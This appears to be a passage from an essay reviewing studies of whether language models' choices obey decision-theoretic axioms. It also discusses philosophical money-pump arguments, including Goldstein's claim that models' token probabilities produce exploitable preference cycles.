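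Reasoning may have helped mainly with the arithmetic. Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble at the point where their expected payoffs were equal. Always choosing the option with the higher expected payoff automatically satisfies all four axioms. Some test questions also stated a clear goal, which makes calculation the obvious response, whereas a question like "Should I tell him?" gives no payoffs or probabilities to calculate with.

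The same model behaved differently when the odds were unknown. It strongly favoured a bet with a known 50% chance of winning over one with an unknown chance. This ambiguity aversion violates the usual extension of expected utility to unknown probabilities, although Andrews notes that some people would consider it desirable in a system facing real uncertainty.

Emotional prompts also changed what models chose more than how consistently they chose. The prompts lowered compliance with the axioms only modestly, but models prompted to feel mild fear never gambled. A utility function can easily describe a model that always takes the safe option, but it differs from the function that fitted the model's choices before the prompt.

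### Prices

Prices allow a stricter test, because the amounts have to agree as well as the rankings. Suppose a model says that a traveller would pay at most $400 for hotel room X and $500 for room Y. The hotel lists X at $300 and Y at $350. X is then worth $100 more than it costs and Y is worth $150 more, so the traveller should accept Y in place of X until its price rises by another $50. In general, if U(x) and U(y) are the most the traveller would pay and p and q are the listed prices, the acceptable rise is

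r = [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p].

If the model puts r at $20 when asked directly, its answers differ by $30, though both favour Y. If it puts r at −$10, its answers favour different rooms.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both kinds of question. The questions were about flights, apartments and hotels for users whose tastes the prompt described. The researchers asked each question 15 times in separate contexts, which distinguished persistent disagreements from random variation.

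The direct answer differed significantly from the calculated one in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. The two methods clearly favoured different offers in only 2% to 12.5% of comparisons.

They also tested whether the dollar values of exchanges add up. If moving from A to B is worth $10 and moving from B to C is worth another $10, moving directly from A to C should be worth $20. A model that answers $12 still ranks C above B above A, so it satisfies transitivity, but no single set of dollar values fits its answers. Significant gaps of this kind appeared in 6% to 69% of comparisons, and clear reversals in at most 4%.

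Even the best-fitting dollar values left an average error of 2% to 6% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. Qwen 3.6 27B had the largest hotel error but the fewest significant disagreements of any model. The low number of disagreements probably reflects noisier answers rather than more consistent ones, since noise makes real disagreements harder to detect.

The models were estimating what somebody else would pay, so the errors may reflect poor estimates rather than confused preferences of their own. The formula also assumes that an extra dollar matters equally however much the traveller has already spent. People's stated prices are known to shift with the wording of the question. Ford and colleagues did not run their test on people, so it is unclear whether the models did worse than people would.

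### Irrelevant options and wording

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios by replying with a single letter. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. The researchers checked whether models rejected a dominated portfolio (one with a lower return and more risk), made transitive choices, treated two identical portfolios equally, and kept the same odds between two portfolios when a dominated third was added. The table shows scores for six of the models, where 1 is perfect.

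| Model | Rejects dominated option | Transitive | Treats identical options equally | Unaffected by added option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |

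The transitivity score covers only triples in which the model picked A over B and B over C, or the reverse of both. Random answers would score 0.5, and even Claude 4.5 Haiku, the lowest-scoring of the 12 models, was far above that.

The last column measures independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that an extra option should not change the odds between the existing ones. The score is

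2 / (1 + e^|D|),

where D is the change in the logarithm of the odds. Gemma 4's 0.122 corresponds to odds that change about fifteenfold. If the model had favoured A by 30 to 1, such a change would leave it favouring A by 2 to 1, with the same winner. If it had favoured A by 3 to 1, it could end up favouring B by 5 to 1.

Models with firmer preferences tend to score lower on this measure, because their odds have further to move. When Buchanan and Foster trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to hold the same attitude to risk with increasing firmness, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.50, while transitivity stayed perfect. Of the 12 original models, Gemma 4 had the firmest preferences and Llama 3.1 8B the weakest, which probably explains part of the gap between their scores.

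A low score for identical options does no harm in itself, since both letters stand for the same portfolio. Position matters more when the options are different but close. In seven open-weight models, position never determined the choice when one portfolio dominated the other. It determined 14% of choices that traded return against risk, and 42% when the two portfolios were about equally attractive. This partly supports Mazeika and colleagues' view that models choose by position when they are indifferent, but 14% is a lot for choices with a real trade-off.

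#### The same options in other words

Rewording the question could change a model's preference. Llama 3.1 8B was clearly averse to risk in the original wording, but its estimated risk aversion fell to about one-sixtieth of that level when the same numbers appeared in a compact list. The fitted formula can be applied to a choice between a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation and one with a 12% return and a 40% standard deviation. It implies that the model would pick the safer portfolio about 57% of the time under the original wording and the riskier one about 53% of the time with the list. The model's transitivity score was at least 0.99 in both cases. A model can therefore rank options consistently within each wording and still reverse its preference between them, though neither preference was strong here.

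When Buchanan and Foster told four small models to explain their thinking before choosing, the estimated effect of position grew in all four. The models' preferences also became firmer, but the effect of position grew faster. This seems to conflict with Tak and colleagues' results and with Won and colleagues' finding that reasoning made DeepSeek-V4-Flash much less likely to stick to one letter. The results may differ because those studies switched on a built-in reasoning mode, whereas Buchanan and Foster only changed the prompt.

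### Which failures bear on value judgments

GPT-4o scored 1.000 on both the risk budgets and transitivity between portfolios, but 0.301 when researchers added an irrelevant option. The studies used different versions of the model, but the results would be compatible even for a single version, because transitivity depends only on which option wins each comparison, while the test with an added option depends on how often an option wins.

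*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that results on tests like these vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. The subject matters especially when testing values, because questions about money have a common unit and often a formula, and a model that applies the formula will look coherent on both budgets and gambles. There is no formula for how much kindness makes up for a given loss of honesty, so a perfect score on portfolios is weak evidence that a model will be coherent in cases like the friend with the failing project.

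A model that prices an exchange at $20 in one answer and $50 in another may have a firm ranking of the options and a poor sense of dollar amounts. The inconsistency matters to a developer who feeds the figures into a program, but it is weak evidence about the model's values unless the preferred option changes too. The effects of position, wording and extra options don't depend on arithmetic, and they are most likely to change the answer when two options are nearly equal, as they often are in hard moral questions. Wasson and colleagues found large order effects with descriptions of wrongdoing that contained no prices or odds.

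A researcher could use the friend's case to test, without any numbers, whether an irrelevant alternative affects the model's choice between the full truth (A) and encouragement (B). The extra option should be worse than both on every value at stake, such as praising the project to the friend's face and mocking it behind his back. Adding it gives no reason to think differently about A and B. If it changes only the odds of choosing A over B, the strength of the model's preference depends on which other options are listed. If it reverses the preference, a user could get the opposite advice merely by mentioning an option that nobody would take.

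## The money-pump argument against cyclic preferences

Finding a preference cycle does not show that anything is wrong with having one. The best-known objection is that cycles can lead someone to pay for something they could have kept for free. Decision theorists call a series of trades with that result a money pump, and they still disagree about what it proves.

### The dean and the three contracts

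Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. In Gustafsson's version, a dean has three contracts for a new professor: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank lowers her salary by only $500. But she prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in salary is large enough to outweigh rank.

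She starts with A and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C. She pays another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can offer her the same trades again.

Davidson and his co-authors may have had a simpler objection to cycles, one that doesn't depend on trades. On Gustafsson's reading, they meant only that the professor would regret choosing any of the three contracts, since she always prefers another one.

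The standard version of the pump needs only one payment. Let A− be A minus a sum of money so small that the agent still prefers A− to B. The agent starts with A and receives up to three offers: C for A, then B for C, then A− for B. If it judges each offer separately, it accepts all three and ends up with A−, although it could have kept A by declining the first.

### Why foresight stops the standard pump

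An agent that knows about all three offers can avoid the loss by backward induction. It works out what it would choose at the last decision, uses that prediction to make the decision before, and so on back to the start.

At the third offer, the agent would exchange B for A−. If it accepted B at the second offer, it would therefore end up with A−. It prefers C to A−, so it would decline and keep C. Accepting the first offer therefore means ending up with C instead of A. The agent prefers C to A, so it makes this one trade, pays nothing, and stops.

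Defenders of the money pump can't avoid this by keeping the later offers secret. A swindler who knows more than the victim can exploit anyone, so the victim's loss wouldn't be a sign of irrationality. The pump shows a fault in the preferences only if it works on an agent that knows the whole set-up.

In 2000, Wlodek Rabinowicz published a money pump that exploits an agent that reasons by backward induction. The exploiter repeats any offer that the agent declines, up to a total of three offers, and backward induction then leads the agent to make all three trades and end up with A−. But this reasoning depends on what the agent would do after declining an offer that it should have accepted. An agent that had just made such a mistake might reasonably doubt that it would choose well next time, and then it could not use backward induction to predict its later choices.

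### The Upfront Money Pump

In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) removed this weakness by changing the order of the offers. The agent again starts with A and knows which offers are coming, but accepting any offer now ends the dealings.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It pays a little and keeps A (A−) | It receives offer 2 |
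| 2 | It exchanges A for B | It receives offer 3 |
| 3 | It exchanges A for C | It keeps A for free |

At offer 3 the agent would take C, because it prefers C to A. At offer 2 it is therefore choosing between B now and C later, and it would take B. At offer 1 the choice is between A− now and B later. It prefers A−, so it pays to keep what it already has, although declining all three offers would have left it with A for free. In the dean's office, the professor would pay $20 to have the other two contracts withdrawn.

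Backward induction is easier to defend here because each choice it recommends ends the dealings. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz assume only that the agent stays rational, and expects to stay rational, at points it can reach without making a mistake. Suppose it could rationally decline the first two offers. It would then still be rational at offer 3 and would take C. But it would have foreseen this at offer 2, where it could have taken B, which it prefers to C, so declining offer 2 would have been a mistake. Now suppose it could rationally decline offer 1. It would then take B at offer 2. But it would have foreseen this, and it prefers A− to B, so declining offer 1 would also have been a mistake.

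The loss can be large. If the agent would keep each preference even if the preferred option cost one cent more, the exploiter can plan a long series of offers, each priced one cent higher than the one after it. By the same reasoning, the agent will then pay over $1,000,000 at the first offer. The pump also works on cycles of any length.

### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on five premises:

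1. An agent that strictly prefers one option to another would pay some small price for it.
2. The agent knows every offer in advance.
3. Only what the agent can still reach matters to a choice.
4. The agent stays rational and trusts itself to do so, at least until it makes a mistake.
5. Paying for what it could have kept for free shows a fault in its preferences.

The Upfront Money Pump works even though the agent has advance knowledge of the trades. It also requires only modest trust by the agent in its own later rationality. Tom Dougherty tried to remove the need for this trust by giving the agent one unit of each good, so that every trade looks attractive whatever the agent does later. But as Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out, his pump requires goods that come in units and assumes that the agent's current choices do not affect its later ones. The other three premises are more controversial.

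#### Preferences too weak to charge for

*Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, an online essay, questions whether a small enough payment always exists. If a cent is too much, the exploiter could instead ask the agent to accept a tiny chance of losing $1. But that chance has to come from coins or some other physical process, and no such process can produce arbitrarily small probabilities. An agent might therefore prefer A to B without being willing to give up anything to get A instead.

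The essay's author concedes that such an agent is almost indistinguishable from an indifferent one, but insists in the discussion below the essay that the two still differ, because the agent would choose A over B every time and would happily go round the cycle for free. Gustafsson points out that the payment can be a loss of anything the agent cares about, not just money, and that it is not irrational to give away money one does not value.

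The objection applies to very few cycles. In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent pays for only one preference in the cycle. Because the argument requires only a possible case, the case can start from whichever option the agent would pay most to keep. The agent would be safe only if it held every preference in the cycle so weakly that it would pay nothing to satisfy any of them.

#### Sticking to a plan

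An agent could also decide at the start to decline all three offers and stick to that plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) quotes his description of it as a cooperative arrangement between a person's present and future selves. A resolute agent keeps A without paying anything. It rejects the premise that only the outcomes it can still reach matter, because it also considers its earlier plan. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* similarly objects that an agent that recognises the scheme can refuse a trade it would otherwise like and end up better off.

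The plan is difficult to follow at offer 3, when the exploiter can take nothing more from the agent. The agent prefers C to A and can have C for free, but the plan requires it to turn C down.

Gustafsson examines several accounts of how an agent could do this. He considers it irrational for the agent to act against its preference, because the preference is supposed to reflect everything the agent cares about. If the agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan, it escapes by giving up the cycle, which Gustafsson calls "a victory for money-pump arguments". If it makes itself unable to accept later offers, it uses an option that was not in the original problem, and the exploiter could charge for that option. The agent might instead care about keeping to its plans, but Gustafsson denies that having made a plan is in itself a reason to follow it.

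His case against resolute choice is strongest if a preference is an all-things-considered judgement. If a preference is only a pattern of choice, an agent that picks C over A in a single choice but A over C at offer 3 has a context-dependent preference, with no cycle at offer 3 for the pump to exploit. A defender of the money-pump argument would then have to argue that the earlier offers should make no difference, which is the point in dispute. Resolute choice may also be hard for people in practice, and *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* calls its psychological feasibility a fundamental problem.

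Arif Ahmed proposed a different rule in 2017. Roughly, an agent should avoid any step that might lead, through choices it would allow itself, to an outcome it would reject if it could choose among all the outcomes at once. Under this rule the agent declines A− at offer 1. Gustafsson replies that the agent will then take B, which it likes less than A−, so declining was a mistake. Ahmed answers that even if the agent is irrational, nobody has exploited it. This answer may satisfy someone worried about losing money, but it doesn't defend the rationality of cycles.

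#### From a loss to a fault

Paying at offer 1 makes sense for an agent that expects to end up with B otherwise. Gustafsson objects to the set of preferences that prevents the agent from keeping A for free. To conclude that those preferences are irrational, he needs the further principle that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent to act irrationally in at least one possible situation. The reason for this principle is that whether an agent is rational should not depend on luck.

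This is also Gustafsson's reply to people who say they will never meet such an exploiter. It answers the objection, but it leaves the argument with no practical reason to avoid cycles. Gustafsson accepts this, and does not claim that cycles are likely to do harm or that it is useful to be without them.

A practical argument would need evidence that people face real pressure to be consistent. Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, describe one source of such pressure, which is traders who profit from other people's inconsistencies. Agents in such a market pick up informal rules through a process like natural selection, so rational behaviour should be most visible where such trading is most intense. That is plausible for currency dealers, but someone deciding whether to tell a friend the truth has much less reason to worry about being inconsistent, because there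 is no market in such judgments.

Some philosophers doubt that the loss shows a fault, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave the question open in their paper. Brian Hedden compares the agent at different times to the two players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Neither is irrational, so perhaps the agent isn't either. Gustafsson replies that the players want different outcomes, whereas the agent wants the same things at all three offers. The reply seems right as far as it goes, because an agent that agrees with itself about everything ought to be able to coordinate, and only the cycle prevents this agent from doing so.

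Another reason to doubt the argument is that the same reasoning counts against other common preferences. Imagine a patient choosing between a treatment with a known 50% chance of a cure and two untried treatments, exactly one of which would work. Many people would prefer the known odds to either untried treatment. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) construct a money pump for people with such preferences. They conclude that if it is irrational to be vulnerable to a money pump, it is irrational to have this preference. Someone who finds the patient's preference reasonable can conclude instead that vulnerability to a money pump does not prove irrationality.

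#### An endless series of offers

Critics also say that the argument proves too much, because an exploiter with infinitely many offers could trap even an agent that maximises expected utility. Suppose the exploiter keeps offering the agent a little more money on top of A. The agent can stop at any time and keep its gains, but if it accepts every offer, it must return everything and pay a fee. Each offer is better than the last, so an agent that prefers more money seems bound to accept them all and end up worse off.

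Gustafsson replies with a proof by contradiction. If rationality required the agent to accept every offer, an agent with foresight would see that accepting the first leads to the loss, and would decline it. So rationality cannot require the agent to accept them all.

Wherever the agent stops, it still misses a larger gain. Gustafsson therefore counts only exploitation as a sign of irrationality, not the loss of a possible gain. He tentatively advises walking away with A at once, because any later stopping point would be arbitrary. That means turning down free money, which is awkward for a theory of rational choice. But this problem arises because the series is endless, and the pump against cyclic preferences needs only three offers.

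### The self-torturer

Each step in a finite series can also look attractive. In Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each step up is too small for him to feel, and he can never turn the device down. The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do* (2009) describes a version in which he earns $10,000 for each step. At each setting, he prefers to go one higher. By setting 1,000, he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly return it all to be back at 0.

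The self-torturer's preferences form a cycle. He prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000 over 999, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. None of these 1,001 preferences looks foolish by itself, which makes the case a good defence of cyclic rankings. Quinn thought most people are in a similar position. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), he compares the man to people who enjoy one more bite or puff, which makes no noticeable difference, although a great many would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* uses the term "dynamic choice problem" for any series of choices that serves a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well.

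#### What the man should do

According to Andreou, in *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Quinn advised the man to pick an acceptable stopping point and stick to it. This is resolute choice again, and the same objection applies. Under standard theory, the man may not give up something he would prefer to have, all things considered, and at the stopping point he prefers to go one step further.

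Quinn's defenders have tried to explain why the self-torturer may stop anyway. In *The Problem of Self-Torture*, White (2015) considers an approach based on when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. If revising a plan requires new information, a man who planned to stop at setting 15 and finds that it feels exactly as he expected has no reason to reconsider. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman appeal instead to vague projects, such as living a reasonably comfortable life. No single step ruins such a project, but enough of them will. Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that pursuing the project can justify stopping before any particular step has made the difference.

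Gustafsson answers that the man's preferences are cyclic and that the money pump shows they are irrational. Suppose the man is at 0, and an exploiter first offers to take the device away for a small fee. If he declines, the exploiter offers him setting 1,000 with its $10 million. Each time he declines a setting, the exploiter offers the next one down with $10,000 less, down to setting 1. At the last offer he would choose 1 over 0. At the offer before it he would therefore choose 2 over 1, and the same reasoning leads back to the second offer, where he would choose 1,000. He foresees this and pays the fee to avoid it, although he could have stayed at 0 for free by declining everything.

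A smoker who pays a friend to hide his cigarettes does so because he cannot rely on his later choices to serve him. A defender of Quinn might say that the man is likewise only being prudent, but this kind of prudence is hardly evidence that his preferences are in good order.

Another reply is that the man lacks good reason to prefer at least one of the steps. Gustafsson points out that two cups of coffee with slightly different amounts of sugar can taste the same but differ noticeably in how they compare with a third. Similarly, the man may be able to tell setting 15 from some higher setting that he cannot tell from 16. The step from 15 to 16 then makes his pain worse, even if he can't feel the difference directly. Suppose we put a dollar value on how much worse each step makes the pain. If the values of the 1,000 steps add up to more than $10 million, at least one must be more than $10,000,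 and he should stop before that step. Quinn's defenders can answer only by denying that the badness of the pain is the sum of the badness of the steps.

### Spectrum arguments

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels use examples in which every step is noticeable. Most people would think many years of slightly milder pain worse than a year of excruciating pain, a much longer period of still milder pain worse again, and so on. After enough steps, the pain is a very mild ache that lasts for an enormous length of time. Yet most people would choose the ache over the year of excruciating pain. Someone with these preferences favours each pain over the next in the series but the last over the first, which is a preference cycle.

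The chooser ranks neighbouring options by duration but ranks the two ends by intensity. Cases like this motivate Temkin's view that transitivity can fail when different features matter in different comparisons. Unlike the self-torturer, this chooser is not overlooking an imperceptible harm.

One reply, which removes the cycle but is hard to accept, is that the ache would be worse if it lasted long enough. Nobody has a reliable sense of what a million years of anything would be like, so the intuition about the two ends may be the one to give up.

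Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve instead compare the argument to Zeno's paradox, in which a runner never arrives because he always has half of the remaining distance to go. Every step might be right without the series ever reaching a mild ache. Suppose pain starts at an intensity of 100 and longer duration can make up for a drop of 10, then of 5, then of 2.5. However many such steps follow, the intensity stays above 80. Temkin and Rachels must therefore claim more than that some small drop is always acceptable. They need the drops to stay large enough to reach a mild ache. This stronger claim is not obviously false, since a drop of one point in a hundred seems small next to a hundredfold increase in duration.

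A third possibility is that a person has no ranking of two neighbouring pains somewhere in the middle of the sequence. The chain of strict preferences would then break, and the person's preferences would be incomplete rather than cyclic.

Even if the cycle is real, it is unclear what a money pump would show about it. Temkin and Rachels make claims about which outcomes are better, not only about what people prefer. If they are right, someone who always preferred the better outcome would be open to exploitation, and a defender of their view could accept this as a consequence of judging the outcomes correctly.

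Some outcomes may also be impossible to trade. Gustafsson discusses a cycle from population ethics among three possible populations. In the first, many people live very well. The second adds many more people whose lives are barely worth living. The third has the same people as the second, all with lives barely worth living, but more well-being in total. Many people prefer the first to the third, the third to the second and the second to the first. A pump for this cycle must let the same extra people come into existence at different stages of the trading. That would be impossible if people could not have existed with a different causal history. Gustafsson rejects that view, but the argument then depends on a claim about how people could have come into existence, which the example of exchanging contracts with a dean did not need.

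### What the pump shows about cycles

The Upfront Money Pump makes a very good case that anyone who has a stable cycle of strict preferences, thinks ahead, and chooses by preference among the options still open would, in some possible situation, pay for something they could have kept for free. Concluding that the cycle is irrational requires the disputed assumption that preferences are irrational if they would lead to such a loss. Even with that assumption, the argument does not identify which preference to give up, since the professor could restore consistency by reversing any one of her three.

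The classic argument also covers only cycles. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that it doesn't apply to other failures of transitivity, such as preferring A to B while being indifferent between B and C and between C and A. Gustafsson extends it to these cases with gambles on three events, each of which has some chance of happening and exactly one of which will.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
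|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | C |
| Gamble 2 | B | C | A |
| Gamble 3 | C | A | B |

Compared with gamble 2, gamble 1 gives the agent something it prefers in event 1 (A instead of B) and something equally good in the other two events, so the agent should prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2. By the same reasoning, it should prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1. These strict preferences form a cycle, so the Upfront Money Pump applies to them.

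### Why completeness is more disputed

The example above assumes that the agent is indifferent, but it might instead have no ranking at all. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley imagines someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If the dollar makes no difference, she has a gap in her preferences, which violates completeness.

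*The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) objects that this test can't count against completeness unless we already have a reason to trust transitivity more than completeness. Someone who trusted completeness more could say that she is indifferent in both comparisons and that her indifference isn't transitive.

In a simple pump for gaps, she can trade the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus $1. She might make both trades, since she prefers neither option in either one, but her preferences don't make her accept. Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor way to exploit someone, because she may keep the album. He therefore designed another pump, in which she starts with the egg and accepting an offer again ends the dealings.

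| Offer | If she accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | She keeps the egg and pays $1 |
| 2 | She keeps the egg and pays $2 |
| 3 | She gets the album |
| 4 | She gets the album and pays $1 |

If she declines all four offers, she keeps the egg for free. Gustafsson argues that she should never decline an offer when doing so might leave her with something worse and could not leave her with anything she prefers to it. She might accept or decline offer 4, so if she declines offer 3, she risks paying $1 for an album she could have had for free. She should therefore take the album at offer 3. At offer 2 she has no preference between the egg minus $2 and the album, so she might pay the $2. If she declines offer 1, she risks paying $2 instead of $1, so she should pay the $1.

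She could instead decline every offer. Thornley's general policy of never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down would lead her to do this. Once she has declined the free album at offer 3, she won't pay for it at offer 4, and once she has declined to pay $1, she won't pay $2. She can foresee this at the start, so she has no reason to pay.

Gustafsson replies that the free album is no longer available at offer 4. She can choose only between the egg and the album minus $1, and since she prefers neither to the other, it would not be irrational to take the album. He thinks that she therefore needs to take precautions even if she is certain that she would keep the egg. That is hard to accept, because it means paying $1 to prevent a choice that she knows she won't make.

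Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while Thornley is replying to people who predict that advanced AI systems will come to maximise expected utility. Thornley's reply only requires that an agent follow the policy, whether or not rationality requires it. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) also find that the kind of example used to reveal gaps need not show any obstacle to rational choice.

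The same policy does not protect an agent with a preference cycle. In the Upfront Money Pump, the policy forbids an agent that has turned down B from taking C at offer 3, because the agent likes C less than B. The agent has to keep A, although it prefers C to A. Following the policy thus means acting against a strict preference, whereas the woman with the egg can follow it without acting against any. This is a good reason to take the pump against cycles more seriously. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody (2019) also considers the money-pump argument for transitivity more serious than the one for completeness.

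Gustafsson argued in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) that the money-pump argument for full transitivity fails if rational agents may have gaps in their preferences. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C but not rank A against C. It could then refuse every losing trade without acting against a preference. The argument against cycles of strict preference does not depend on completeness, so this objection would not affect it.

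## Whether a language model can be money-pumped

The kind of money pump Gustafsson describes works only on an agent whose preferences form a cycle. Most tests have found few such cycles in language models, but Goldstein argues that the models are bound to have them because they choose by predicting text rather than by comparing the value of outcomes. If he is right, more training will not remove the cycles, and anyone who trades with a model could exploit them.

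### Goldstein's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A model's choice follows its token probabilities.
2. An ideally rational model's token probabilities respect meaning. For example, its probability of answering "yes" to "is A true?" equals its probability of answering "no" to "is A not true?"
3. Such a model stays uncertain between several rankings of the options.
4. Its answers to separate questions therefore form a cycle, and it will pay to go round it.

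Goldstein illustrates the last step with the mixture of four rankings in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. Someone asks the model in three separate chats whether it would pay a small price to have A rather than B, B rather than C, and C rather than A. A model that always gives its most likely answer answers yes each time, so it pays three times and ends up with what it had at the start.

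A model's answers follow its token probabilities, but a product built on the model can choose between options differently. A program could ask the model to score each option once, store the scores and always choose the option with the highest score. Those choices could not form a cycle, even if the scores were arbitrary.

The requirement about meaning is an ideal that real models don't fully meet. Goldstein mentions the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" could not say who the first woman in space was. He also considers a model that departs from the ideal by answering normally about A and B and about B and C, then adjusting its answer about A and C to be consistent with the other two. He replies that training rewards accurate prediction of human text, and that probabilities adjusted this way would predict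 it less well, but he accepts that this does not rule out such a model. His result is therefore that a model will give inconsistent answers if its token probabilities are consistent with one another and leave it uncertain.

### From uncertainty to a cycle

Even the conditional result is too strong. If one ranking has more than half of the probability, the most likely answer to every question follows that ranking, and no cycle can arise. A cycle may not arise even when no ranking has more than half. For example, if a model gives probability 0.4 to the ranking A, B, C, 0.3 to B, A, C and 0.3 to B, C, A, it picks B over A 60% of the time, A over C 70% of the time and B over C every time. Its most likely answers therefore follow the ranking B, A, C.

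Goldstein argues that a cycle will appear somewhere once a model spreads its probability over enough rankings. Buchanan and Foster prove that drawing a token at random is equivalent to giving each possible answer a score, adding random noise and taking the highest total. This suggests a large class of exceptions to Goldstein's claim. If each option keeps its score from one question to the next, the most likely answer is always the option with the highest score, however uncertain the model is. A cycle among these answers therefore requires the scores to change between questions, and only testing can show whether they do. When Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models about portfolios in isolated sessions and corrected for order effects, four produced no cycles. Goldstein acknowledges that much depends on whether the rankings a model is uncertain between largely agree.

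His argument is stronger when the system draws its answers at random. He thinks two rankings are then enough to produce circular answers, which is nearly right. The rankings A, B, C and B, A, C cannot produce a circle because both put C last. But the model will sometimes pay to exchange A for B and sometimes pay to exchange B for A, so it can still lose money.

Random answers also make a pump unreliable. In the 60% example, a model that samples its answers accepts all three trades in only 22% of attempts. A persistent trader can repeat each refused offer in a new chat, and would then need five requests on average to complete the circle. Repeating offers also works on a model with a consistent ranking. If the model accepts a bad trade one time in ten, the trader needs ten attempts on average. These losses come from noise and the chance to ask again, so they are not evidence of a preference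 cycle.

### Whether training or reasoning removes the uncertainty

Goldstein gives two reasons to expect lasting uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word does best by spreading its probability to match the variety in its training text. Developers also use regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely and, he says, penalises extreme predictions.

Both reasons concern the stage when the model learns to predict text. Developers then train it to give answers that people or automatic graders rate highly, which is different from matching the variety of human opinion. Goldstein treats this further training as irrelevant because the answers still follow token probabilities. But the training can change how uncertain the model is, and his argument depends on that uncertainty.

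The amount of uncertainty varies widely between models. When two portfolios differ in appeal by the equivalent of five percentage points of expected return, Buchanan and Foster's fitted formula implies that, at a temperature of 1, Gemma 4 31B picks the one it ranks higher 99.9% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B does so 55% of the time.

Less uncertainty doesn't guarantee consistency, though, because a model can assign high probability to each of three answers that together form a cycle. When Song and colleagues gave gambles to Llama models, only the versions with chat or instruction training violated transitivity.

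Reasoning before the answer has a similar limit. Once a model has written out its reasons and concluded that A is better, it will almost certainly choose A. But the uncertainty may only have moved earlier, because the reasoning could have reached a different conclusion if it had started differently. *In LLM Reasoning There Is Irrationality on Top of Value Misalignment* reports that longer reasoning made models more rational, with diminishing returns. Rationality there meant maximising expected utility, so the result is only indirect evidence about cycles.

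### The agent of the model and the agent of the context

Goldstein's argument applies when each question goes to a fresh context. He therefore distinguishes two agents that might have the preferences. The agent of the model would have to account for the model's choices across all its conversations. The agent of the context exists only within one conversation, and it could in principle be coherent, because the model can read its earlier answers and keep later ones consistent with them. Goldstein compares this to resolute choice.

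He leaves open whether the agent of the context has adopted coherent preferences from its first answers or still has cyclic preferences that those answers override. Hiding the earlier answers would not show which is true, because it would remove both the new preferences and the override.

Coherence of this kind can also be arbitrary. If a model has a preference cycle in fresh contexts but keeps its later answers in a conversation consistent with its earlier ones, its ranking depends on which questions come first.

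| First answer | Second answer | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | B over C | A, B, C |
| B over C | C over A | B, C, A |
| C over A | A over B | C, A, B |

Nobody can money-pump the model within that conversation, but a seller who controls the order of the questions can make the model rank any of the three options first.

Suppose a model that books travel for a user pays $20 to change from flight A to flight B, then pays $20 to change back later in the same conversation. If the user's meeting moved twice in the meantime, both payments may have been sensible. If nothing changed, the model wasted $40 even though it could read its earlier decision. The same two choices in separate chats would be easier to excuse, because neither chat would have a record of the other. An unexplained reversal within one conversation is therefore stronger evidence that the agent acting in that context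 is inconsistent.

A preference cycle collected from separate conversations is evidence about the model as a single agent across those conversations, but it does not show that a user will get circular answers within one conversation. Such a cycle matters most when many conversations draw on the same account, as when a company runs thousands of copies of a model to buy and sell on its behalf.

### Dutch books

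Goldstein makes a parallel argument about probabilities, using Dutch books instead of money pumps. Rabinowicz explains that Dutch books are arguments for the standard axioms of probability, while money pumps are arguments against cyclic preferences.

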